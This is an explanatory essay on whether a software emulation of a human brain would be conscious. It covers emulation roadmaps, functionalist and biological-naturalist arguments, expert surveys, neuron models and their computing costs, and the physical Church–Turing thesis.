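# Would a software upload of a human brain be conscious?

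## What an upload is, and the questions asked about it

An upload is a computer program that models a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Researchers call the project whole brain emulation; "uploading" is the informal name. Nobody has yet produced an upload of a human or any other mammal, but researchers have drawn up engineering plans. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written after a workshop on the subject in Oxford, set out the roadmap that later work starts from. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) kept the roadmap's definitions and reviewed what had become feasible since.

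### From a brain to a running program

Ideally, uploading begins with recordings of brain activity while the person is alive. A wiring map shows which cells connect, but not how readily each cell fires or how strongly it drives its neighbours. Recordings help to fill in those values. In humans, such recordings come only from clinical settings and cover tiny volumes of the brain, so an upload would have to rely mostly on preserved tissue.

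Preservation means chemical fixation, which holds the brain's fine structure in place after death. Technicians then remove the brain, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section with an electron microscope. The images are detailed enough to show individual synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals to one another. The procedure destroys the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom also considered scanning a living brain without damaging it, and judged this much harder than slicing a dead one.

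Software then aligns the images and traces every neuron from section to section, while human proofreaders correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. A model also needs numerical properties for each cell and synapse, but electron microscopy captures very little of the molecular detail that determines them. Modellers must either label the molecules with another technique or infer the properties from shape and position. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make that inference reliably.

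To run the model, a computer stores the current state of every part and repeatedly applies update rules, which give each part's next state from its current state and the signals reaching it. Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that the builders would need only a complete inventory of parts and the right local rules, not an understanding of how the whole brain produces thought. They also accept that a team might know every component and still have no insight into how the components produce consciousness. The makers of a working upload could therefore be unable to say whether it feels anything.

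Finally, the model needs a body, either a simulated one in a virtual environment or a robot. The builders have to turn the activity of the model's motor neurons into movement and speech, and turn light, sound and bodily signals such as hormones into input for the model. The roadmap assumes that the brain and some parts of the body would be enough for accurate behaviour.

### What makes a model an emulation

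Plenty of programs imitate people without modelling anyone's brain, so the definition has to exclude them. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a brain as a system with a state *x* that changes in steps. The next state depends on the current state and the inputs *I*, and the outputs *O* depend on the state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A computer model has its own states *X*, update rule *F* and output rule *G*. It *simulates* the brain, in their sense, if it gives the same outputs, to within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It *emulates* the brain only if it also produces those outputs through the same internal steps, meaning that *F* is the same rule as *f* once each state of the model is matched to exactly one state of the brain.

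Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

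The formula is too demanding if taken strictly. Brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. If so, no model could track its original for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An upload that met this standard would behave as the original might well have behaved, though not exactly as it would have.

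Both works also define emulation relative to a chosen level of detail, or grain, which can run from whole brain regions down to single molecules, so a model can be judged an emulation only once the grain is specified. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of their report, set a minimum: nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of the synapses, a variety of cell types, neurons modelled at least as single points, and a time step short enough to capture individual spikes. They count a model as "whole brain" if it includes 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume; the threshold in the earlier text was 90% of the neurons. A model can meet the minimum and still be an inaccurate emulation.

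Outside this literature, "simulating" something usually means computing a model whose states stand for the states of that thing. In this broader sense every emulation is also a simulation, and philosophers who ask whether a simulated brain could be conscious are generally asking about emulations.

### Reproduction, consciousness and identity

People who ask whether uploading would "work" may be asking whether a computer can reproduce the brain's processes, whether the result would have experiences, or whether it would be the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom list these as different levels of success. An "individual brain emulation" shows activity characteristic of one particular brain and keeps most of its memories and skills. A "mind emulation" also has the kind of subjective mental states the original brain would have had. A "personal identity emulation" is a continuation of the original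 person.

Sandberg and Bostrom then restrict their roadmap to the levels that do not involve consciousness or identity, and Zanichelli and colleagues also leave both subjects out. So the engineering literature addresses only whether a computer can reproduce what the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom do suggest that enough apparent success would be persuasive evidence that different physical materials can support the same mental states. That seems hasty, because a critic who thinks uploads would be unconscious can still expect a faithful one to behave just like the original, so its behaviour would not count against the critic's view.

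Whether an upload would be the same person as the original is a separate question, since an upload could be fully conscious and still be someone new who merely remembers the original's life. Asking the upload would not settle the question of identity. A respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) observed that a faithful emulation of an uploading enthusiast would by definition still express enthusiasm.

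### The ideas in dispute

Consciousness here means having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the system. For example, a dentist's drill does the same thing to a tooth with or without anaesthetic, but the patient feels pain only without it. Philosophers often call having experiences "phenomenal consciousness" to distinguish it from intelligence, attention or the ability to talk about oneself.

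Turing computation is the kind of computing that digital machines do. A Turing machine, an idealized device that Alan Turing described in 1936, reads and writes symbols one at a time according to a finite table of rules, much as a pupil does long multiplication on paper. According to the mathematical Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can compute anything that a person could work out by following a fixed procedure. The *physical* Church–Turing thesis extends this claim to anything that a physical system can compute. Brain emulation depends on the physical thesis. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess machine consciousness, criticizes arguments that jump from the mathematical thesis to the conclusion that the mind is a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even the physical thesis would not show that anyone could do the computation in practice.

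Functionalism is the view that something is a mental state because of its role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. *Computational functionalism* adds that the roles are computational, so that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever carries it out. On this view, if pain is a particular way of processing signals of injury, weighing them against current goals and changing what the creature will do next time, then any machine that did this processing would be in pain. *From cacophony to hierarchy* attributes much confusion to writers who treat the two views as one. A functionalist may hold that the roles that matter are not computational.

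The main rival view in the debate about machines is biological naturalism, which holds that only living systems can be conscious. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) argues that computation is not sufficient for consciousness, which depends on our nature as living organisms. If so, a mouse might have experiences while a perfect digital model of its brain had none. *AI intelligence, consciousness, and sentience* (2024), a blog post on an earlier draft of Seth's article, distinguishes biological naturalism from biopsychism, the view that everything alive is conscious. Seth allows that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more brain-like or more life-like. An upload is an unusually hard case for him because it would be very like a brain but, on most accounts of life, would not be alive.

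Substrate flexibility is a weaker claim than computational functionalism. It says that the same mental states could occur in some other substrates, where a substrate is the material and machinery in which a process takes place. The usual example is aliens whose cells use different amino acids. Few people would conclude from the chemistry alone that they felt nothing. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* argues that anyone who grants this much should explain why computer chips are too different. That is a fair demand, but it shifts the burden of proof without showing that chips could support consciousness. A biological naturalist can still accept that the aliens are conscious and deny that a computer could be, because the aliens are alive.

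### How the argument for a conscious upload works

The case for conscious uploads needs two premises, together with the fact that the person was conscious to begin with:

- *Functionalism.* Anything with the same functional organization as a conscious brain has the same kind of experiences. Functional organization is the pattern of causes and effects among a system's inputs, internal states and outputs.
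- *Faithfulness.* A computer running a sufficiently accurate upload has the same functional organization as the brain it models.

If functionalism is true and the upload is faithful, the upload is conscious. Under functionalism, consciousness depends only on organization, and a faithful upload has the same organization as the brain. The argument is valid only if both premises refer to the same level of detail. Suppose consciousness depends on how molecules interact inside each neuron, but the upload matches the brain only in the timing of its spikes. Both premises might then seem true, each at a different level of detail, but the conclusion would not follow.

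Some critics deny that an upload would be faithful to the brain. They may hold that the brain does something no Turing machine can compute, or that a faithful model must be at least as detailed as the level of atoms. Sandberg and Bostrom take the second possibility seriously. Their plan requires scale separation, a level at which the larger processes stop depending on the details of the smaller ones, and they say whole brain emulation would be infeasible without it. Another objection is that a computer running a brain model only describes the brain's causal pattern and does not have that pattern. A functionalist can make this objection while accepting that the model predicts every spike correctly.

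Biological naturalists reject functionalism, or at least its computational form, and so do those who identify consciousness with a physical property of the brain. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), a defence of the computational view, lists candidates for what consciousness might require that a digital brain would lack: a chemical substrate, electromagnetic fields, quantum processes and metabolic cycles. These critics can accept that a computer could simulate the brain exactly and still deny that the simulation would be conscious. Someone who thinks that experience *is* a certain electromagnetic field, for example, may agree that a computer can calculate the field exactly but reply that the calculation does not produce it. Proponents of quantum theories may deny that an exact simulation is possible, because they think the brain's quantum processes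 cannot be computed, or they may say only that a computer calculating those processes would lack them.

Others doubt only that anyone will ever build an upload. They may be right, but this doesn't affect the argument, which is about what would follow if someone did.

### Where experts stand

Polls show which of these positions people hold, though they can't settle the question. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports the most detailed one, a survey of 67 people conducted in February and March 2025. It covered "digital minds", meaning computer systems of any kind with a capacity for subjective experience. Eighteen participants were specialists in digital minds, 18 worked on AI research or policy, 7 were professional forecasters, and 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics; the remaining 4 claimed no specific expertise. The median participant put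 the probability that digital minds are possible in principle at 90%, and the most common answer was 100%.

For brain simulations, the median was 88% and the mean 81%, the highest of the three types of system the survey asked about. The question was whether *some* brain simulation, human or animal, *could* in principle have experiences, so these figures don't estimate the chance that a given upload would. Caviola and Saad recruited through digital minds research groups, academic networks, AI policy organizations and professional contacts, and approached people who had published on consciousness and AI welfare. They warn that people who find digital minds plausible or important are probably overrepresented. Philosophers of mind in general seem much more divided. In a 2020 survey that Caviola and Saad cite, functionalism about consciousness was the most popular view, with 36% accepting or leaning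 towards it.

Participants' reasons followed the lines of the argument above. Supporters said that the brain seems special because of how it functions, not what it consists of, and that there is no evidence for a biological requirement. Sceptics answered that computational functionalism is probably false, or that experience might need a biological substrate after all. Despite the confidence in the principle, participants gave a median probability of only 15% that the first digital mind would be a brain simulation, and several pointed to the poor record of large brain simulation projects. The Allen Institute's May 2026 article *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts the emulation of a human brain a few decades away.

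Neuroscientists who work closer to the laboratory sound more guarded. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* (2026) presents the opinions of six researchers at the MIT institute. Like the other group, they are not a representative sample. Four are doctoral students or postdocs, and three of the six belong to one laboratory. Ila Fiete, who directs that laboratory, thinks transferring consciousness could be possible and that the difficulty is scaling up from circuits whose function is already known. Her student Catherine Liang thinks it could be possible if consciousness depends mainly on the brain's functional organization, which is the functionalist premise, but adds that the necessary level of detail is unknown.

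Two students in another laboratory, Jeffrey Brown and Davy Deng, spoke mostly about faithfulness. Brown said the field has no agreed standard for a good enough model. Deng pointed out that biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans* for decades but have not managed to emulate its brain activity. Deng concluded that wiring alone does not contain enough information.

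Alan Jasanoff said that even a full map of the neurons and their interactions would not easily explain why people feel things as they do, though he would "never say never". His reason was that experience does not seem to reduce to anything simpler the way digestion or even life does. Caitlin Lienkaemper accepted that a highly detailed simulation of a human brain could in principle be conscious, but she knows of no theory good enough to justify trusting a measurement of consciousness. Even if a theory worked for human brains, she added, it would be unclear whether its predictions held for machines.

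## The neural processes a digital model would have to include

A neuron receives signals through thousands of synapses, most of them on its dendrites, the branches that spread from the cell body. It sends signals along a single fibre, the axon, which branches to reach synapses on other cells. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A faithful upload has to reproduce how each neuron turns its inputs into outputs, along with any influences that reach neurons outside synapses.

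### One signal, from synapse to synapse

When a spike reaches the end of an axon, the axon releases a chemical transmitter into the narrow gap between it and the next neuron. The transmitter binds to receptors on the receiving dendrite and opens channels that let ions (electrically charged atoms) flow through the membrane. At an excitatory synapse, where the transmitter is usually glutamate, this flow raises the voltage inside the cell. At an inhibitory synapse, where it is usually GABA, the open channels hold the voltage down. A resting neuron sits at about −70 millivolts relative to the fluid outside, and one excitatory input often changes the voltage at the cell body by less than a millivolt.

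The change in voltage spreads along the dendrite and weakens as current leaks out through the membrane. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, report average speeds of 0.9 metres per second in the dendrites of one type of human neuron and 0.7 in the equivalent rat cells. Signals from different synapses combine along the way. They would roughly add up in a passive cable, but NMDA receptors, one kind of glutamate receptor, pass much more current when the local voltage is already high, so a cluster of neighbouring synapses can produce a far larger response than the sum of their separate effects. The NMDA current also lasts for tens of milliseconds, so the inputs need not arrive at the same instant.

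If the voltage at the start of the axon climbs high enough, sodium channels open there. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage further, which opens more sodium channels. About a millisecond later these channels shut, potassium channels open, and potassium flows out and brings the voltage back down. This brief pulse, called a spike, travels the length of the axon at full size. At each synapse it lets in calcium, which triggers the release of transmitter. Release is probabilistic, and repeated firing temporarily raises or lowers its probability.

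Synapses also undergo longer-lasting changes. A synapse tends to strengthen if an input arrives just before the receiving cell fires, and to weaken if it arrives just after. Sandberg and Bostrom cite experiments in which the direction of the change depended on the order of the spikes to within 5 milliseconds. They suggest that an upload without any synaptic change would be a severely confused mind, unable to form new long-term memories. It is less clear how much of the underlying chemistry a model needs. About 200 chemical species take part, but many may be redundant ways of doing a few basic jobs. Published models range from a single number per synapse to networks of more than 30 reacting substances. Sandberg and Bostrom guess that a handful of variables per synapse would cover most of what experimenters have observed.

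### Two equations for a neuron

The simplest model in wide use that produces spikes is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

τ dV/dt = −(V − E) + R I(t)

If V reaches θ, the model records a spike and resets V to V_r.

*V* is the voltage across the membrane, *t* is time, and *dV/dt* is the rate at which the voltage changes. *E* is the resting voltage. *I(t)* is the total input current at time *t*, and *R* is the membrane's resistance, so *R I* is the voltage that a steady current would eventually add. The time constant *τ*, usually 10 to 20 milliseconds, sets how fast the voltage approaches its new level or leaks back to rest. *θ* is the threshold, and *V_r* is the voltage after a spike.

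Suppose the cell rests at −70 millivolts, fires at −55 and has a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A current that would raise its voltage by 10 millivolts brings it only to −60, so the cell never fires. A current that would raise it by 20 millivolts makes the cell fire after about 28 milliseconds, and again at regular intervals as long as the current lasts.

The equation treats the whole cell as a single point, so it leaves out dendrites. It also leaves out ion channels, so its spikes have no shape and its threshold is fixed. It represents the inputs only as a total.

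Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a more physical model in 1952, based on recordings from the giant axon of the squid:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

dx/dt = α_x(V) (1 − x) − β_x(V) x,  for x = m, h and n

*C* is the membrane's capacitance, the charge needed to change its voltage by a given amount, and *I* is again the incoming current. The three subtracted terms are the sodium (Na), potassium (K) and general leak (L) currents through the membrane. Each *g* is the largest conductance that type of channel can reach, and each *E* is the voltage at which its current stops and reverses. The variables *m*, *h* and *n* run from 0 to 1 and describe gates in the channels. Each sodium channel behaves as if it had three *m* gates, which open quickly when the voltage rises, and one *h* gate, which closes more slowly. It conducts only when all four are open,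 so *m³h* is the fraction of sodium channels conducting. Potassium channels have four slow *n* gates. *α* and *β* are the rates at which closed gates open and open gates close, and both depend on the voltage.

The threshold arises from the feedback between voltage and sodium channels, so nobody has to write it into these equations. But this model too describes a single point, unless a modeller joins many copies into a branching chain of compartments. It has two types of voltage-gated channel, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom counted at least 143 genes in that family of channels. It also holds every *g* and *E* constant, so nothing in the cell's chemistry can change its excitability, and the ion gradients that drive the currents never run down. A real neuron uses energy continuously to maintain these gradients.

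The extra realism takes much more computation. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a comparison by the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich, who counted the arithmetic operations needed to simulate each millisecond of a neuron's activity. The integrate-and-fire model took 5 operations and reproduced 3 of the biological features on his list. The Hodgkin–Huxley model took 1,200 and reproduced 19. Izhikevich's own two-variable model took 13 and reproduced 21, although its variables do not correspond to any particular channel. So a model may produce the right spikes without containing the mechanism that causes them in a cell.

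### Computation in the dendrites

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, estimated how much a single-point model misses. They started from a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, where pyramidal cells are the main type of excitatory neuron. The model included the cell's full branching shape, nonlinear channels and both kinds of synapse. They fed it random patterns of input, recorded its voltage and spikes, and trained artificial neural networks to predict that output from the same input. These networks have layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of signals from the layer before and passes on a simple function of it. The size of the smallest network that predicts the output well is a rough measure of the neuron's complexity.

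An artificial neural network needed only one hidden unit to match an integrate-and-fire neuron, but seven layers with 128 channels each to match a cortical neuron. The seven-layer network scored 0.991 at predicting spikes to the millisecond, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) reported that the version of the study published that year gave a range of five to eight layers. Most of the cortical neuron's complexity came from its NMDA receptors.

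A score of 0.991 may still not be good enough for an upload. Beniaguev and colleagues used a false-alarm rate of 0.2% for the simpler neuron. At a thousand predictions per second, that means about two wrong spikes every second, though some may be real spikes predicted slightly early or late. The network also matched a computer model rather than a living cell, so it lacks anything the model omitted.

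The finding means that a faithful upload would need more computation than one simple unit per neuron, but it may need less than a detailed model of every neuron. The trained network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model, without representing any ion channels. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, it simulates the neuron without emulating it. A brain model built from such networks might still count as an emulation at the level of whole neurons, because the neurons would affect one another as they do in the brain.

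Human neurons seem harder to match than rat neurons. Shapira and colleagues, including Segev and London, compared models of human and rat pyramidal cells from the upper layers of the cortex. The human models were based on tissue that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours. Artificial networks of every depth tested fitted the human cell less well than the rat cell. The human model could produce about 25 separate NMDA-driven events in its dendrites at once, compared with 14 in the rat model. Some human dendrites also produce a calcium spike when either of two input pathways is active but not when both are. This is the logical operation "exclusive or", which a single unit that adds its inputs and applies a threshold cannot perform.

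The direct way to represent these processes is to divide each neuron into compartments small enough to have nearly uniform voltage, often 10 micrometres long or less, and solve Hodgkin–Huxley-type equations in each. Sandberg and Bostrom assume about 10,000 compartments per neuron, or about 10¹⁵ for a human brain.

### Chemical signals that bypass the wiring

Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, change how neurons respond to other signals. They can make a cell more excitable, speed up learning at a synapse, or shift a whole circuit from one firing pattern to another. Older antihistamines, for example, make people drowsy because they block the brain's receptors for histamine, a neuromodulator that helps keep people awake. Some neuromodulators also spread beyond the synapse that released them. In simulations that Sandberg and Bostrom cite, a single release of dopamine was detectable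 by other synapses up to 20 micrometres away.

A modeller can represent a neuromodulator as a concentration that varies from place to place and adjusts quantities that the standard equations hold fixed, such as the potassium conductance *g_K*. Finding the right values is much harder. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators in 2008 and expected about 50 further transmitters, because the genome codes for many receptors whose chemical partners nobody had identified. They thought modelling all of these interactions was probably crucial. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues found that brain models still largely omitted neuromodulation and that recordings of neuromodulators across large parts of the brain remained sparse.

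Nitric oxide, a small gas molecule that passes through cell membranes, spreads further, reaching 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres from the cell that releases it. Zanichelli and colleagues give a density of about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre for the mouse brain, so a sphere there with a radius of 0.1 millimetres would contain about two million synapses. A wiring map would show no connection between most of them and the cell that released the gas.

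The evidence that nitric oxide alters neural signalling is limited. Its main known function is to regulate the local blood supply. Sandberg and Bostrom say it may also have a role in memory. They conjecture that it explains an experiment in which strengthening one synapse made others within about 10 micrometres easier to strengthen for ten minutes. If nitric oxide does matter, including it in an upload would take relatively little computation, because a substance that spreads so fast and so widely can be modelled with a coarse three-dimensional grid of concentrations.

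### Glia and electric fields

Glia are the brain's other main class of cells. Some wrap axons in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up spikes, and others control the chemistry of the fluid around neurons. Experiments have shown that waves of calcium spread from one glial cell to the next and affect nearby neurons, although biologists long thought glia only played a supporting role. Glia also release transmitters that excite or inhibit neurons, and neurons influence glia in turn by releasing neuromodulators that change glial calcium levels.

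None of this shows how finely a model would have to track glia. If glia only adjust energy supply and background chemistry, a few slowly changing variables for each small region might be enough. If each glial cell processes its own signals, Sandberg and Bostrom say an upload would have to include glia individually, which would multiply the storage at least tenfold. Processing would grow much less, because glial calcium changes over seconds and a computer could update it far less often than a neuron's voltage.

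Neurons can also affect one another through electric fields, without a synapse, in a process called ephaptic coupling. When a neuron fires, current flows through the fluid around it. Where cells are tightly packed, some of that current passes through neighbouring cells and makes them more or less likely to fire. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence for this in the olfactory system and in nerve bundles that have lost their myelin, along with a claim that it carries signals in the hippocampus. They argue that myelin and the fluid-filled space between cells should keep the effect small and local in most of the brain. They add that everyday external electric fields seem to have little influence on the nervous system.

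A program could include the field by dividing the brain into about 1.4 × 10¹² small blocks and calculating the field in each. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that this would need around 10 terabytes of memory, much less than the neurons need, but about as much processing as a detailed model of every neuron and glial cell. Seth lists electromagnetic fields and freely diffusing transmitters among the processes that might not be Turing computations, but these estimates assume only that a computer can approximate them closely enough.

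### Spikes that may protect the cell

Neurons often fire without apparent input, in sleeping animals and even in slices of tissue in a dish. Chintaluri and Vogels (2023), in *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis*, propose that some of these spikes protect the cell from harmful by-products of its own metabolism. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a neuron's energy, make the fuel molecule ATP from its spent form, ADP, by passing electrons along a chain of proteins. When a neuron receives little input, it uses little ATP, so ADP runs short and the chain stalls. Electrons then leak out and form reactive oxygen species, which are toxic in high doses. A spike uses ATP, which replenishes the ADP and restarts the chain.

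In their simplest model, the cell's excitability depends on the amount of reactive oxygen multiplied by how far ATP is above or below a reference level. When this product is high, the cell fires without input. If ATP depletion pushes it far enough below zero, the cell stops firing even when input arrives. Depending on how much ATP the cell uses per spike and at rest, it can stay silent, fire occasional single spikes, fire in bursts or fire continuously.

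This is still a theory. Other types of cell produce more reactive oxygen when they use little energy, but Chintaluri and Vogels say nobody has observed this in neurons. But they identify more than 15 biochemical pathways through which a cell's metabolic state could alter its ion channels, and they model fruit fly neurons whose firing reportedly changes in this way.

If neurons fire some spikes to burn fuel, those spikes still reach other neurons just like any others, so an upload that left them out could get the activity of the wider network wrong. Modellers often add random background activity to their networks. On this theory, part of that activity would depend on what each cell had recently been doing, and random noise would miss that dependence. Adding two variables per neuron, one for ATP and one for reactive oxygen, might be enough to capture it. Whether metabolism matters for experience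 itself, and not only for the timing of spikes, is a separate question.

### Levels of detail and what they cost

Sandberg and Bostrom arranged the possible models in eleven levels, each more detailed than the last. The table gives their 2008 estimates for simulating a human brain in real time. It leaves out the two coarsest levels, which represent only broad functions or whole brain regions, and the quantum level, for which they gave no figures.

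| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Network populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Each neuron's spikes and each synapse's state | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in each compartment | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of metabolites and transmitters | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
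| 7. Proteome | Also protein concentrations and gene activity | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| 8. Protein complexes | Also the states of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell they are | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
| 10. Single molecules | Position and motion of each molecule | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

The memory required hardly changes from level 4 to level 5, but the processing increases ten-thousandfold because detailed dendrites require intensive calculations in every compartment, at time steps of about a tenth of a millisecond. Sandberg and Bostrom claimed only order-of-magnitude accuracy for their figures. Applying Izhikevich's count of 1,200 operations per millisecond to 10¹⁵ compartments, for example, gives about 10²¹ operations per second, a tenth of the entry in the table.

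In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, the consensus was that an upload would need a model between levels 4 and 6. Two participants hoped a coarser model would be enough, and two thought levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. A 2014 forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute centred its assumption near level 5, but it took that assumption from the same workshop, so it isn't independent support.

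In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that a human-scale simulation would need 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory and about 10¹⁹ operations per second. For a mouse, they estimated 1 to 2 terabytes and 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Their human estimate has ten times the processing of the 2008 estimate for a spiking network and less than half the memory, so the two reports are fairly close on what a network of simple spiking neurons would require. But 10¹⁹ operations per second is a thousandth of the 2008 figure for level 5, and far too few to simulate 10,000 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments in every neuron. The newer estimate is therefore too low if an upload needs detailed dendrites and no substitute that takes less computation will do.

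In the 2008 report, raw processing power looked like the main hardware obstacle, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues point to memory capacity and how fast processors can exchange data.

### What a model can average over

A model can average over the finer processes, instead of simulating them in detail, only if the brain has scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behavior can be modeled without tracking the small-scale details. Sandberg and Bostrom's plan requires this. In a laser, an accurate model of the light as a whole can ignore the individual atoms. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies keep altering large ones, so a model can't ignore the small ones. Nobody knows which case the brain resembles more closely, and the answer may differ from one process to another.

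Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced a decision about a sensation, so a very small disturbance can sometimes change behaviour. But synapses contain so few molecules of some substances that their numbers fluctuate widely by chance. Brains work despite this noise, so they probably do not depend on the exact path of each molecule, though they may well depend on the molecules' statistical behaviour.

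Parra (2025) argues in the blog post *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"* that those who want to leave out processes such as field coupling bear the burden of proof. Mitchell Porter replies in a comment that such processes do not threaten the computational theory of mind, since they only require a somewhat more fine-grained simulation than people had assumed. Parra is right that nobody may assume that a process is irrelevant, but a long list of processes doesn't show that each one matters.

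Parra also points out that a simplified model works only within limits. For example, a fluid simulation without atoms will not predict what happens when an electron beam hits the fluid. Even in ordinary life, an upload would have to respond correctly to fatigue, hunger and fever to behave like the original person, and these states act largely through the slow chemistry that simple models omit.

An experiment could in principle settle whether a model needs to include each process. Sandberg and Bostrom propose building a reference model at the highest possible resolution, then removing detail step by step until its behaviour changes. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, and collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual animals. Any such test would have to run long enough to capture slow changes, because dendrites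 grow and retract over months and long-term learning depends on changes in gene activity that take minutes to hours. A simplified model could therefore match the original for a minute and diverge later. Nobody has yet been able to make this comparison for a whole brain of any species.

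## Whether digital computation can capture what a brain does

Adding detail to a brain model helps only if a digital computer can handle the processes involved. Some critics think that digital hardware sets a limit no amount of detail can remove. Their case, the subset argument, runs as follows:

1. A digital computer only performs discrete steps according to fixed rules.
2. A brain may do this too, but it also works through continuous, chemical and precisely timed processes.
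3. A digital computer therefore covers at best part of what a brain does.

If consciousness depends on the remaining part, an upload would lack it.

The first premise simply describes Turing computation. Seth provides much of the support for the second premise. He names continuous variables, random elements and chaos as sources of functions that no Turing machine computes exactly. He adds that a Turing computation depends only on the order of its steps, whereas a brain may depend on exactly when things happen. Tomer Fekete of Stony Brook University reached a similar conclusion by analysing a digital computer that simulates a network of neurons. He argues that the formal match between the two is only partial, and that the computer cannot realize some essential properties of neurons or of experience.

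The conclusion may mean that a computer cannot calculate what the remaining processes will do, in which case an upload would sooner or later stop behaving like a brain. Or it may mean that a computer can calculate them but does not carry them out by doing so, as *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) argues. Only the first claim threatens the upload's accuracy, and mathematics and physics can provide a good deal of evidence about it.

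### Continuous change in discrete steps

The integrate-and-fire neuron shows how a program deals with a continuous quantity. Take again the cell with a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a threshold 15 millivolts above rest, driven by a steady current that would eventually raise its voltage by 20 millivolts. If *v* is the voltage above rest, the equation has an exact solution:

v(t) = 20 (1 − e^(−t/20))

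The voltage reaches 15 millivolts when *t* = 20 ln 4, or about 27.7 milliseconds.

Most brain models have no exact solution, so programs advance them in small steps. The simplest procedure, Euler's method, works out how fast the voltage is rising at the start of each step and assumes that it keeps rising at that rate until the end:

v(new) = v(old) + (Δt/20) (20 − v(old))

With a step Δt of 5 milliseconds, the voltage rises from 0 to 5, 8.75, 11.6, 13.7 and then 15.3 millivolts, so the model fires at the fifth step.

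| Time step | First spike in the model | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 25 ms | 2.7 ms early |
| 1 ms | 28 ms | 0.3 ms late |
| 0.1 ms | 27.7 ms | less than 0.03 ms early |

The coarsest model fires early because the real voltage rises more and more slowly, and Euler's method ignores the slowing within each step. The 1-millisecond model fires late because it checks the threshold only at the end of a step, and at 27 milliseconds its voltage is still 14.99. Mathematically, a programmer can make both errors as small as the task requires by shortening the steps.

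Small errors can add up, though. With a step of 0.1 milliseconds, the model makes each interval between spikes about 0.026 milliseconds too short. After a thousand spikes, or 28 seconds, it is almost a whole spike ahead. A smaller step or a better method would delay this error, so a claim that the model is accurate always needs to include how long it stays accurate.

Precise timing raises no separate difficulty for calculation. In an interview with Middlebrooks (2025), the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano treats timing as a fundamental computation in brains. A program can represent it by giving each event a time on a simulated clock, however long the processor takes over each step. Speed matters once the upload controls a robot or talks to someone, because its responses then have to arrive on time. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (Dror, Bergerbest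 and Salti, 2025) reports a deeper objection from Buonomano. He thinks that consciousness unfolds in continuous time, whereas a digital computer can be paused without affecting its computation. This objection therefore concerns how the computer runs rather than what it can calculate.

### The modest and bold theses

One neuron model proves little about brains in general. The general claim is the physical Church–Turing thesis, which Piccinini (2011) divided into a modest and a bold version in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*. The modest version is that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical system can compute, and the bold version extends this to any physical process at all. On Piccinini's view, the planets do not compute anything as they orbit the sun, so the modest version does not apply to them.

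The modest thesis likewise applies to a brain process only if that process is a computation. Seth can therefore accept it and still deny that a computer captures everything a brain does. He finds the bold thesis unconvincing, but a defender of uploads needs it, or at least the part about brains.

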